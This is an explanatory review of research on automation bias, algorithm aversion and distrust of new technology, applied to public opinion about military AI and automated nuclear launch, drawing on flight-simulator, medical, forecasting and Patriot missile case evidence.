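# Automation bias and distrust of new technology in public judgements of military AI

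## The two hypotheses and what each predicts

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that helps armed forces find targets, choose courses of action or fire weapons. Public opinion of it depends partly on whether people expect it to work. Research on automation offers two conflicting hypotheses about these expectations: that people trust automated systems too much, and that they distrust new machines, especially after seeing them fail.

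The two hypotheses make opposite predictions about nuclear weapons. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) asked whether people would think a nuclear arsenal more or less likely to fire by mistake if a computer, rather than a human leader, decided when to launch. A mistake here means a launch when nobody has crossed the line that the threatening country drew. If people overestimate how accurate computers are, they should think the computer safer. Schwartz and Horowitz preregistered the opposite prediction. They expected distrust because the technology is new, because computers have recently made conspicuous errors (flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX caused fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019, and chatbots such as ChatGPT make mistakes), and because films like *Dr. Strangelove* and *The Terminator* show automated arsenals ending in disaster. They concede that one paper cannot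 separate these reasons, so a result in their favour would show that people expect failure but would not show why.

Public opinion on military AI matters because governments consider what voters will accept. Schwartz and Horowitz cite an experiment in which Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo found that members of the Israeli parliament were more willing to use military force when the public favoured it, because they feared the political consequences of defying public opinion. *Atomic Responsiveness* (Herzog, 2025) examines the same question for nuclear strikes, using an experiment that varied the level of public support described to British parliamentarians and British and American officials. A government has more freedom to buy automated weapons if its public thinks they are reliable, and may hold back if its public expects accidents. Fear of accidents can also help the country that owns the weapons.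 *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), the journal version of their study, adds that people facing an automated threat may prefer to back down rather than risk an accidental launch.

### Over-reliance, refusal and expected failure

Automation bias means relying on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants, even against contrary evidence. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) divides the resulting mistakes into two kinds. A commission error is acting on a system's wrong advice. The UK Post Office, for example, wrongly prosecuted 736 sub-postmasters for embezzlement based on figures from a faulty accounting system, despite plenty of evidence against them. An omission error is failing to act because the system gave no alert. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the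 ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

Researchers disagree about why automation bias occurs, and the explanation affects what the bias predicts about public opinion. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, distinguish two explanations in the experimental literature. In the first, people use the machine's output as a mental shortcut because checking it takes effort, even if they don't think highly of the machine. In the second, people overestimate what the machine can do and defer to it. Jovchevski and colleagues use this distinction to separate a weak form of the bias, in which the operator never looks at the contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which the operator sees the evidence and follows the machine anyway. Only the overestimation explanation yields a clear prediction for the nuclear question. Someone who follows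 computers to save effort could still tell a pollster that computers make dreadful mistakes. So a survey in which most people expect the automated arsenal to misfire would count against widespread overestimation, but not against the shortcut explanation.

Algorithm aversion means rejecting an algorithm's advice, or preferring a human's, although the algorithm is at least as accurate. Refusing bad advice is sensible, so it doesn't count. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, likewise describe people who discard an algorithm despite evidence in its favour. A military example is the destruction of Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, the combat system aboard the USS *Vincennes* correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken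 judgement instead.

Distrust of novelty is the expectation that a machine will fail because it is new, because similar machines have failed, or because fiction shows them failing. It is easy to confuse with algorithm aversion, which is the refusal of a machine's advice. A person can refuse advice without expecting the machine to fail. Horowitz and Kahn predicted, for instance, that people who feel sure of their own ability at a task will give less weight to any adviser, human or machine. A person can also expect a machine to fail when there is no advice to refuse, as when a citizen answers questions about an automated nuclear arsenal. Distrust of novelty may also be justified, because some new machines do fail, whereas algorithm aversion is a mistake by definition.

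People need not lean towards either automation bias or algorithm aversion. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin point out that heavy over-reliance on a machine rules out heavy refusal to use it, but people who don't over-rely on it won't necessarily refuse it. They may simply rely on it as much as its record justifies.

### Belief, reliance and support

Researchers who report on "trust" in military machines may have measured any of three things:

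- **Belief about reliability** is an estimate of how often the machine gets things right, or how likely it is to fire by mistake.
- **Reliance** is conduct: whether the person follows the machine's advice.
- **Support for use** is a political preference about whether the armed forces should have the machine and employ it.

A survey can record belief and support by asking. Reliance needs a task. In the usual design the participant gives an answer, sees the machine's advice and then gives a final answer. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) takes the cases in which the person's first answer disagreed with the machine's and measures how often the person switches. Where the answer is a number, researchers can use the "weight of advice", which *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) describes as the distance a person moves from the first estimate towards the advice:

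weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first guesses 100, sees advice of 140 and settles on 130 has a weight of advice of 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. Someone who ignores the advice scores 0.

The standard account of how belief and reliance connect comes from engineering. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) use a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. They treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. Each step can fail to lead to the next. For example, an operator may trust a system and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on. The model does not cover support for use, because Lee and See wrote about people who operate machines, and most citizens who favour or oppose a weapon will never operate it.

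A radar operator may think that her identification software is wrong about one aircraft in three. On duty, she still accepts nearly every label it gives, because she has twenty seconds for each contact and no other source. At home, she tells a pollster that her country should never buy a missile that fires on such labels by itself. She thinks the software is unreliable, but she relies on it heavily and opposes the weapon. Her neighbour thinks that computers identify aircraft better than any officer does, and would gladly follow their advice. He opposes the same missile because he wants a person to answer for every killing. Their shared answer to the pollster doesn't show that both doubt the technology.

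There is evidence for the operator's pattern. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier research in which people accepted advice despite reservations about the system that gave it, and *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) notes that higher trust does not necessarily lead to more reliance. What people say they believe about a system is therefore weak evidence of how they will act, and vice versa.

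### The machines and the degree of human control

How much a mistaken belief matters depends on what the machine is allowed to do without a person. Specialists commonly distinguish three human roles. A human "in the loop" must approve the machine's actions before it takes them, a human "on the loop" watches and can stop it, and a human "out of the loop" does neither. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) use "supervised autonomy" for a system that acts while a human watches, and "full autonomy" for one that acts for a time without a human watching.

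A decision-support system recommends an identification, a target or a course of action, which a human "in the loop" accepts or rejects. A prominent example is the American Maven Smart System, which combines image recognition with other battlefield data. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, twenty people using it matched the targeting performance of a cell of more than two thousand staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The right to reject a recommendation can make little difference in practice, and there is disagreement about how much difference it has made in Gaza, where Israel used a system named Lavender to search for suspected combatants. Jovchevski and colleagues cite evidence that analysts sometimes spent only seconds on a target. They add that analysts with no time to check would be misusing the system, which is a different fault from automation bias. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin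 think the early reports of such haste were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept.

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A person may still supervise it, and the same hardware can run with more or less supervision. In their 2024 report, Kahn and colleagues contrast the US Army's handling of the Patriot air-defence missile, which relied more on the machine, with the US Navy's handling of the ship-borne Aegis system, which relied more on the crew. Autonomy appeals to militaries partly because a drone that can finish its mission alone is less vulnerable to an enemy who jams its radio link. Respondents who read only the words "autonomous weapon" may picture anything from a supervised missile battery to a drone that cannot be recalled, so researchers have to specify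 the degree of human control in the survey's wording.

Nuclear command and control is the set of sensors, communications, people and procedures used to order nuclear weapons to launch or keep them from launching. Many countries automated parts of it long ago, including early warning and missile targeting, mostly with fixed if-then rules. Horowitz and colleagues observe that such rules work well in predictable settings but often badly in novel ones. Automated nuclear launch goes much further, because a computer launches a weapon when it detects set conditions, with no further human decision. The nearest known precedent is the Soviet system Dead Hand, also called Perimeter. Once activated, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to detect a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil. If it detected one and found no working link to the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to an officer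 in a bunker. Schwartz and Horowitz call the system semi-autonomous because that officer still had to act.

The United States, China, Britain and France have each made some public commitment to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, but Russia has not. In August 2026, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) described an informal understanding between Washington and Beijing not to automate nuclear decisions, and called for a binding agreement among more nuclear powers. Promises about the launch decision do not cover the steps before it. The New Republic argues from government documents and contracting records that AI is entering American nuclear operations at those earlier steps, and that assurances about a human in the loop have drawn attention away from this.

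### What counts as trusting too much

We need a standard to call a belief "too trusting". Lee and See use calibration, the match between how reliable a person thinks a system is and how reliable it actually is. Let *r* be the system's true reliability, such as the share of aircraft it identifies correctly, and let *p* be the reliability a person perceives. Over-trust means *p* is above *r*, and under-trust means *p* is below *r*.

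Suppose a system identifies 90 aircraft in 100 correctly, so that *r* = 0.90. A respondent who expects 97 correct answers over-trusts it by 7 points, and one who expects 75 under-trusts it by 15. Both know that a human analyst gets 85 right. The respondent who expects 75 will show algorithm aversion, choosing the analyst over the machine and losing five correct identifications in every hundred. Someone who expects 88 from the machine also under-trusts it, but still correctly chooses it over the analyst. The over-truster chooses the machine too, and would be wrong to do so only if the analyst were better than the machine, getting 95 right, for example. A wrong belief about the machine leads to the wrong choice of adviser when the human's reliability lies between the machine's expected reliability, *p*, and its actual reliability, *r*.

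The researcher who writes the questions for a laboratory task knows *r*, but outsiders do not know it for most fielded military systems. Armed forces keep test results secret, trials differ from combat, and a figure from one theatre may not hold in another with different weather, terrain and enemy deceptions. Even so, someone can check a targeting system against images whose contents are known. Automated nuclear launch cannot be checked this way, because there is almost no record of nuclear war to test it against. Waiting for errors would not help either, because an observer would need about 3,000 years of operation without a false launch to be 95 per cent sure that the yearly risk of one is below one in a thousand, and quiet years would reveal little about the risk in a crisis.

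Many studies therefore set *r* aside and compare trust in a machine with trust in a human who does the same job. This comparison can show which of the two people trust more, but not whether their trust is miscalibrated. For example, respondents might put the chance of an accidental launch at 20 per cent under a human leader and 30 per cent under a computer. They would then trust the computer less than the human, but if the true chance under the computer were 40 per cent, they would still trust it too much.

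## The case that people trust automated systems too much

Most of the evidence for over-trust comes from people using machines to do a task, such as pilots, doctors, drivers and missile crews. In the 1990s the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier studied cockpit computers with NASA and argued that machines meant to reduce human error also create new errors, because people check less when a computer is checking for them. According to Romeo and Conti's *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (2025), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey saw this bias as overlapping with complacency, which means people becoming less watchful over a machine that usually works. Kahn and colleagues, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), extend the argument to weapons and add that a machine's design or an organisation's rules can produce over-reliance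 even in well-trained people.

### How over-reliance builds up

An operator might have a computer that recommends actions and gauges that show the state of the equipment. The recommendation already provides an answer, and checking the gauges takes effort and usually changes nothing, so the operator stops checking. Skitka calls this "short-circuited" analysis in *Automation*, her final report to NASA. On this account, the operator acts before looking at the gauges, rather than seeing a contrary reading and discounting it.

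As hours pass without a problem, operators check the gauges less and turn to other work, until they take the absence of an alert as proof that nothing is wrong. David Lyell and Enrico Coiera's 2016 review of the experiments found that constantly accurate automation produces more of these errors than automation whose accuracy varies, presumably because occasional failures keep people checking. Romeo and Conti report that the review also found people are more likely to trust a machine too much when its output is hard to verify.

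People also come to feel that they share responsibility with the automated system. They clap and cheer less loudly in a group than alone, and in Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000), Skitka suggested that they also make less effort when one member of the team is a computer. The evidence for this is mixed. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that airline pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors. But when the experimenters tried to make pilots feel accountable, performance did not change significantly, so careful people may simply be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. *Check the box!*, a 2023 study of hiring software by Kupfer and colleagues, cites flight simulations in which accountability did reduce the bias. In the hiring study, according to Romeo and Conti, stressing people's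 responsibility did not significantly change how thoroughly they checked.

Time pressure and heavy workloads strengthen all of these tendencies because they make checking harder and leave less attention for monitoring. In an experiment by Cao and colleagues, reviewed by Romeo and Conti, people with less time to decide after seeing an AI's suggestion stayed closer to it, and people with longer to study the problem beforehand trusted their own judgement more. However, even hurried participants resisted the suggestions on spatial reasoning problems. The bias also appears when people have only one task, so it does not require a heavy workload.

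Alberdi et al. (2009) object that the term "over-reliance" can mislead. It implies that an operator who missed a hazard trusted the machine too much, when several other mechanisms could explain the lapse.

### Errors with and without a computer

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the best-known experiment, which Skitka's NASA report describes in more detail. Eighty students flew a simple flight simulator. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button whenever they passed certain points on a map, and pressed other buttons when a gauge entered its red zone. Half also had a monitoring aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told this half that the aid might miss events or give wrong instructions, but that the gauges and map were always right.

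The aid gave no alert for six of the session's 100 events, and for another six it recommended something that the gauges or map contradicted.

| Average result per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses, 88 events where the aid worked | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Events missed, 6 events where the aid gave no alert | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Wrong recommendations followed, out of 6 | 3.9 | No aid to follow |
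| Correct responses, all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the events it failed to flag, compared with 3 per cent for students without it. The aided students also followed 65 per cent of its wrong recommendations, although they could have caught each error by glancing at an instrument they knew to be infallible. Only one of them followed none of the six wrong recommendations, and almost a quarter followed all six.

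The aid still improved performance overall, by five events in a hundred. Using it was sensible, but its users should have checked it. An average gain like this would not be very reassuring with weapons, where one wrong shot can outweigh many quick and correct responses.

On average, the students underestimated the aid, yet they still relied on it too much. They estimated that it caught 81 per cent of events and that 82 per cent of its instructions were right, when the true figure for both was 94 per cent. Students who thought the aid made them more accurate committed more errors of both kinds, as did those who thought it took over some of their responsibility. But the group as a whole made these errors while underrating the aid, which fits the explanation that people rely on aids to save effort better than the explanation that they overestimate them.

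Professional pilots showed a similar gap between what they believed and what they did. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning system announced an engine fire that did not exist. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators would show a real fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine anyway, then wrote in a questionnaire that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. In the experiment by Mosier and colleagues, pilots who described their decisions afterwards were also likely to "remember" expected signs that had never appeared.

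These errors are hard to train away. In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka tried adding a second crew member, telling students they must verify the aid's recommendations, and displaying the word "Verify" beside each one. None of these measures led to a significant improvement. Teaching students about automation bias reduced the average number of wrong recommendations they followed from 3.8 to 2.6 out of six, but did not reduce the number of events they missed.

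### What the reviews add

Medicine provides the largest body of later evidence. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, pooled results from healthcare and found that wrong computer advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26 per cent compared with no computer advice. This effect is much smaller than the flight simulator results might suggest. A stricter measure is how often clinicians abandon their own correct decision for wrong advice. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, an article from a patient-safety magazine, cites a range of 6 to 11 per cent from the same review.

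PSQH also describes a case involving the similarly named drugs Dilantin, which prevents seizures, and diltiazem, which treats heart conditions. A pharmacy worker accepted diltiazem as the correct drug in the ordering system. A nurse later noticed that the display on the dispensing cabinet did not match the handwritten entry on the patient's record, but trusted the display. The nurse's mistake is an example of what Jovchevski and colleagues call the strong form of the bias, because the nurse had seen the contrary evidence.

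Some recent studies have found very large effects from automation bias. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the product credibility, and twelve of the next forty were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80 per cent to 20 per cent among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced ones. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, warns against applying these figures to ordinary practice, because the researchers simulated the product and chose how often it would fail. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, also from 2026, cites a randomised trial that found significant automation bias in physicians' diagnoses when they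 used a large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT.

Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 studies from 2015 to 2025, with 19,774 participants, including eleven studies on healthcare and five on national security. They found that trust was a central influence on over-reliance but could not explain it alone. In one of the studies, by Gaube and colleagues, radiologists rated advice lower in quality when it was labelled as coming from an AI, but relied on it anyway. Explanations of the AI's reasoning often failed to help. Heatmaps that showed radiologists where the software had found something suspicious improved their accuracy when the software was right but encouraged over-diagnosis when it was wrong. People relied less on wrong advice when the system made them think first, for example by requiring an answer before showing the AI's suggestion, but they liked these systems less.

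Not every study in the review found automation bias. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found that people making employment decisions followed algorithmic advice selectively, when it matched an ethnic stereotype. Two other teams found no automation bias and put more weight on confirmation bias, the tendency to favour whatever supports an existing belief. The review's 35 studies show that over-reliance occurs in many professions, but they are weak evidence of how common it is, because Romeo and Conti searched for studies of over-reliance and excluded those that dealt only with trust calibration or acceptance of AI.

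### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Highly trained people can over-rely on a machine when its design encourages them to. Kahn and colleagues illustrate this with aircraft. Airbus builds in limits that pilots cannot override, while Boeing traditionally gives the pilot final authority. Both approaches have good safety records, but an investigation of Air France Flight 447, an Airbus that crashed in 2009, raised the concern that years of protective automation had eroded pilots' skills. When ice disrupted the speed readings and the autopilot shut off, the crew had to fly manually amid confusing alerts, and they stalled the aircraft.

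The main military example used to support this view is the Patriot air-defence missile during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A Patriot crew could identify radar tracks by hand or let the computer do it, and they could approve each shot or let the system fire automatically unless they stopped it. The missile had earned a reputation for success in the 1991 Gulf War. By 2002 Army guidance made automatic engagement the default, because a crew facing a ballistic missile has very little time to decide.

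On 23 March 2003 a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both crew members. Soon afterwards an American F-16 pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it. On 2 April Patriot missiles destroyed an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot. In both shootdowns the system had classified a friendly aircraft as an incoming missile. Kahn and colleagues stress that the system did not always fire by itself. In some of the incidents it was in semi-automatic mode, and a human operator made a commission error by confirming an attack on a wrongly identified track.

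In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. It blamed a combination of human and machine failures, including the system's operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software, which the board considered poorly suited to the mission. Critics also faulted the Army for drilling crews by rote instead of training them to use their judgement. Operators had learned from the guidance, their training and the success of 1991 to react fast and trust the system. One researcher whom Kahn and colleagues quote concluded that a semi-automatic system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automatic.

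The Navy's Aegis system has comparable automatic modes, but the Navy organised its crews around human decisions. Several qualified officers and sailors help identify an aircraft, and they can do so by hand even when the system is in an autonomous mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warned that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft might well be malfunctioning, and advised sending as many aircraft as possible to look at an unidentified contact. It also said that if time was short and no correct reply came, the crew must assume the contact was an enemy, so a crew that doubted its equipment might still fire. The Navy also had its own disaster with the USS *Vincennes*.

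This comparison is good evidence that an organisation can teach its people to trust a machine too much. But it covers only a handful of accidents in two services with different missions, so it can't show how much difference the teaching makes. The board's criticism of the displays and software also makes bias harder to diagnose, because a crew that follows a bad display when it has no better evidence is badly equipped and may not be biased. The F-16 pilot's attack had nothing to do with a Patriot crew's trust in its own system.

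Horowitz and colleagues raise the same concern about nuclear early warning, where users might defer to the system in a crisis instead of using their own judgement. The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov declined to do so in 1983. The researchers' concern is about the people on duty, and it may or may not apply to the citizens who live under those systems.

### From operators to the public

A person answering a survey has a paragraph of text and as much time as she wants. She has no gauges to monitor, no competing tasks and no long record of correct alerts to make her complacent. Most of the causes of automation bias are therefore absent. For her answers to show over-trust, she would need a general belief about machines, such as that computers do not make mistakes. She would also have to apply that belief to a weapon she has never seen, and keep it even when the question mentions the possibility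 of error.

Skitka's NASA report describes a test of a similar situation. Across three studies, 200 students read about an aeroplane, a car or a nuclear power plant in which the computer and the gauges disagreed. They were told how often each source was right and chose which to follow. On a scale from −1 (always the gauges) to +1 (always the computer), their choices averaged 0.01, −0.01 and 0.04, which shows no overall preference for the computer. Students generally favoured the more reliable source, although in the car and power-plant studies many tended to follow whichever source indicated a problem and called for action. This tendency was strongest when ignoring a real fault in the reactor could have released radioactivity.

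The bias disappeared once everyone had seen both sources, which Skitka took as evidence that people in the simulator had failed to look at the gauges. The results are also a reason to doubt that the bias carries over to surveys, though not a conclusive one. Her students had exact reliability figures, while people who read about a military system usually have none and must make their own estimate. A general faith in computers could influence that estimate.

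There are signs that people put too much faith in automated systems. PSQH lists the belief that technology analyses better than people do among the causes of automation bias. Kahn and colleagues attribute part of the British Post Office scandal to a myth of "infallible systems", and the officials involved did not have to decide within seconds. Duan and colleagues, whose study Romeo and Conti review, found that users who learn to trust one AI system carry that trust over to the next, although they don't normally assume that one person is reliable because another was.

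Of the operators studied, drivers are the most like the general public. In 2016 Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, wrote after testing the company's Autopilot that he had become so comfortable with it that he drove past exits while absorbed in emails and calls. Within weeks a driver died when Autopilot failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. He had been watching a film and had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. The American road-safety regulator later examined nearly a thousand crashes and found at least 13 fatal ones in which foreseeable misuse by drivers appeared to play a role. These cases show that ordinary people can expect too much of a machine. But these drivers had used the system and seen it work, and most citizens will never have comparable experience of a missile battery.

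*Algorithm Appreciation*, by Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore (2019), provides the best evidence that people without such experience could also trust automated systems too much. In one experiment, 202 people guessed someone's weight from a photograph, saw advice and then gave a final estimate. Everyone received the same number, but some read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from other people. On average, participants moved 45% of the way from their first guess to the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30% when they thought it came from people. Logg and colleagues found the same preference when people forecast the chart positions of songs and predicted how attractive one person would find another. Nobody was overloaded or had watched the algorithm succeed, so the difference must have come from assumptions participants already held.

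Preferring algorithms to other people does not by itself show over-trust. Participants gave the algorithm's advice a weight of 0.45, which means they moved less than halfway towards its number. If the advice was at least as accurate as their own guesses, and its errors were unrelated to theirs, moving halfway or further would have made their estimates more accurate on average. They may have trusted the algorithm too little, and other people even less. The preference for algorithms was also weaker when the alternative was the participant's own judgement, and national security professionals gave the algorithm less weight than lay people did.

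A trust game by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024), also in Romeo and Conti's review, tests something closer to automation bias in the strict sense. Players decided whether to cooperate with a partner whose past decisions they could see, and received advice that the researchers attributed to either an AI or a human expert. They relied more on advice attributed to an AI, even when it contradicted the information in front of them. However, the stakes in both experiments were small, and the researchers did not ask participants to estimate how often a machine fails.

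Klingbeil and colleagues also suggest that people's trust depends on the task, and that people tend to prefer machines for calculation and other mechanical tasks, and humans for social or ethical judgements. A nuclear launch decision involves both. People who see it mainly as a question of fact, such as whether an enemy has crossed a stated line, should expect fewer mistakes from a computer if they prefer algorithms for such questions. People who see it mainly as a moral decision may prefer the human leader, and their general respect for computers would not clearly predict their answers.

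## The case that people distrust new machines, above all after failures

People might distrust a new machine because they have seen one fail, because they have never used one, or because films show such machines killing people. Schwartz and Horowitz gave all three as reasons to expect people to fear an automated nuclear arsenal, but each predicts something different.

If errors cause the distrust, people should trust a machine until they see it fail, and then lose more trust in it than in a person who made the same mistake. If unfamiliarity causes it, distrust should be highest before anyone has used the machine and should fade with use, even if the machine makes occasional mistakes. If films cause it, people should be most wary of machines that resemble the ones on screen, such as armed robots and computers that control missiles. They should not be wary of software that forecasts airline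 traffic, even if it is new. People who watch more of these films should also be more fearful.

### What people do after seeing an algorithm make mistakes

The best evidence concerns how people react to errors. Statistical models usually forecast better than people do, yet people often prefer a human forecast. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, suspected that this happens because people forgive human mistakes more readily. A driver who picks a slow route forgives the mistake, but may stop using a satnav that makes the same one.

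In their first study, 361 people played business school admissions officers. They read the applications of real former students and predicted how well each had done compared with classmates, on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers had built a statistical model that made the same predictions from the same information. First, one group saw how 15 of the model's forecasts turned out, a second made 15 forecasts and saw how those turned out, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Before forecasting the results of ten more applicants, everyone had to choose whether their own forecasts or the model's would count for all ten. They earned a dollar for each counted forecast within five points of the truth.

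People who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to bet on the model. The same thing happened in three further studies. In two of them, with 410 and 1,036 participants, people ranked American states by number of airline passengers, and the people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. In the other, 354 people chose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's, so pride in their own work cannot explain the result. Seeing human errors did not significantly reduce the share who chose the human.

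Across all five studies, including one that tested different ways of paying participants, 83 per cent of the people who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better. Those who saw this were still less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it forecast, although in one of the four comparisons the difference was too small to rule out chance.

The answers that people in the first study gave about their beliefs are just as informative as their choices:

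| Average answer in the first study | Saw neither | Saw own forecasts | Saw the model's | Saw both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the model (1 to 5) | 3.04 | 3.17 | 2.49 | 2.63 |
| Confidence in own forecasts (1 to 5) | 2.70 | 2.47 | 2.60 | 2.66 |
| Model's forecasts expected to be within five points | 47% | 48% | 28% | 37% |
| Own forecasts expected to be within five points | 37% | 27% | 33% | 32% |

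The model was right about 18 per cent of the time and the participants about 14 per cent, judging by the bonuses that each would have earned. People who had not seen the model at work therefore expected it to be right more than twice as often as it was. Seeing its errors brought people's estimates closer to the truth but made their choices worse. They still overestimated the model, so by the standard of calibration they trusted it too much. But they also showed algorithm aversion, because they turned down the more accurate forecaster.

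Beliefs do not fully explain that choice. People who had seen both sets of forecasts expected the model to be right slightly more often than they were, and were about equally confident in each, but participants who had seen the model perform mostly bet on the human. In the largest study, Dietvorst and colleagues looked separately at people who thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect forecast. Of these, 63 per cent bet on the model if they had not seen it err, and 55 per cent if they had. Reliance can therefore fall further than people's stated beliefs suggest. But participants answered the questions about belief after choosing, so some may have adjusted their answers to justify the choice.

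People may apply the double standard because they think machines cannot learn. Participants rated the model better at weighing information consistently and avoiding obvious mistakes, but rated humans better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. Someone who thinks this way may expect a human to learn from an error but a machine to keep repeating it. These ratings were exploratory, and the researchers did not test whether the beliefs caused the choices. They did find evidence against another explanation, that people choose humans in the hope of a perfect forecast, since participants in every group thought the model more likely to produce one.

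These results support the idea that errors cause distrust, but they are evidence against unfamiliarity as a general cause. Participants with no experience of the model were more confident in it than in themselves. Logg and colleagues likewise found that people gave more weight to advice from an algorithm they had never seen used than to advice from a person. But forecasting exam results or airline traffic is harmless, and unfamiliarity may matter more when a machine is armed.

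People also seem to object less to an imperfect machine when they keep some control over its output. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. People can adjust the output of a decision-support system but not an automated nuclear launch. If the finding carries over to weapons, the same error should reduce trust more in a system that acts alone than in one whose output people can adjust.

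### How over-trust can turn into distrust

People can trust a machine too much at first and too little later, for the same reason. The evidence comes from experiments in which students looked for a camouflaged soldier in photographs of Fort Sill, an American army base. An automated aid indicated whether it had detected one.

In *The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003), Mary Dzindolet and colleagues reported three studies of automated decision aids. Participants at first considered the aid trustworthy and reliable, but after they saw it make errors, they distrusted even aids that performed well. Explaining why the aid might err prevented this loss of trust, but it also increased trust and reliance when the aid did not deserve them.

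An earlier report for the US Army, *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), shows how high the initial expectations were. In one experiment, students were about to view 200 photographs with help from either the automated aid or a previous participant, and were warned that the helper was not perfect. On average, they expected the machine to make 14 errors and the human to make 46. A machine that was right nine times in ten would have made 20 errors and so would have disappointed them.

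A simple calculation shows why high expectations can make a single error so damaging. Suppose a person thinks that a computer either works, in which case it errs once in 100 cases, or is broken, in which case it errs half the time. She is 95 per cent sure that it works. She also thinks that a human analyst is either competent, and errs in 20 cases out of 100, or incompetent, and errs in half. She is 95 per cent sure that he is competent. Then she sees each of them make one mistake. By the rules of probability:

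chance that the computer works = (0.95 × 0.01) ÷ (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.50) ≈ 0.28

chance that the analyst is competent = (0.95 × 0.20) ÷ (0.95 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.50) ≈ 0.88

Before the mistakes, she expected the computer to err in about 3 per cent of cases and the analyst in about 22 per cent. Now she expects 37 per cent from the computer and 23 per cent from the analyst, so she switches to the analyst. Her reasoning was correct, but it started from the mistaken belief that a working computer hardly ever errs. An explanation may preserve trust by showing her that a working computer can still make some errors, such as mistaking a person-shaped shadow for a person.

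On this account, evidence that people trust machines too much does not refute the claim that they distrust machines after failures, or vice versa. Someone who has never thought about computer errors might call an automated weapon very reliable, then call it dangerous a week later after reading about a crash.

How people receive a machine's advice can also affect whether they rely on it too much or too little. In one of the soldier experiments that Dzindolet and colleagues describe, students saw the aid's verdict before giving their own. They were wrong 27 per cent of the time when the aid was wrong and 13 per cent of the time when it was right, which the researchers took as a sign of over-reliance. In other experiments, students answered before seeing the verdict, and at the end chose whether their own answers or the aid's would earn them cafeteria vouchers. Among those who had learned that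 the aid was far more accurate than they were, 81 per cent still chose their own answers.

Distrust accounts for only part of that refusal. In one of these experiments, 23 per cent of participants explained their choice by writing that they trusted the aid less than themselves. Others felt they should earn a reward through their own work. Participants gave this reason more often when their helper was another person (44 per cent) than when it was a machine (17 per cent), so it has little to do with doubts about technology. Some may have liked being in control. Because the motives are mixed, a high rate of refusal in an experiment does not mean that distrust was equally common.

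People do not always abandon a machine that fails. In an experiment by John Lee and Neville Moray, which Dzindolet and colleagues also describe, participants ran a simulated orange-juice plant for two hours a day over three days. They could operate each part by hand or leave it to the computer, and one part failed periodically. They rarely changed their initial choice, even after a failure. These participants would have had to switch methods while running the plant, whereas Dietvorst's participants made a single choice about the future. A citizen judging a proposed weapon is closer to Dietvorst's participants, since she has no existing habit to change.

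### When one machine's failure counts against another

Nobody has seen an automated nuclear arsenal fail, so errors can make people distrust one only if people generalize from the failures of other machines. Schwartz and Horowitz assume that people do this when they cite the Boeing 737 MAX and ChatGPT as reasons for public distrust.

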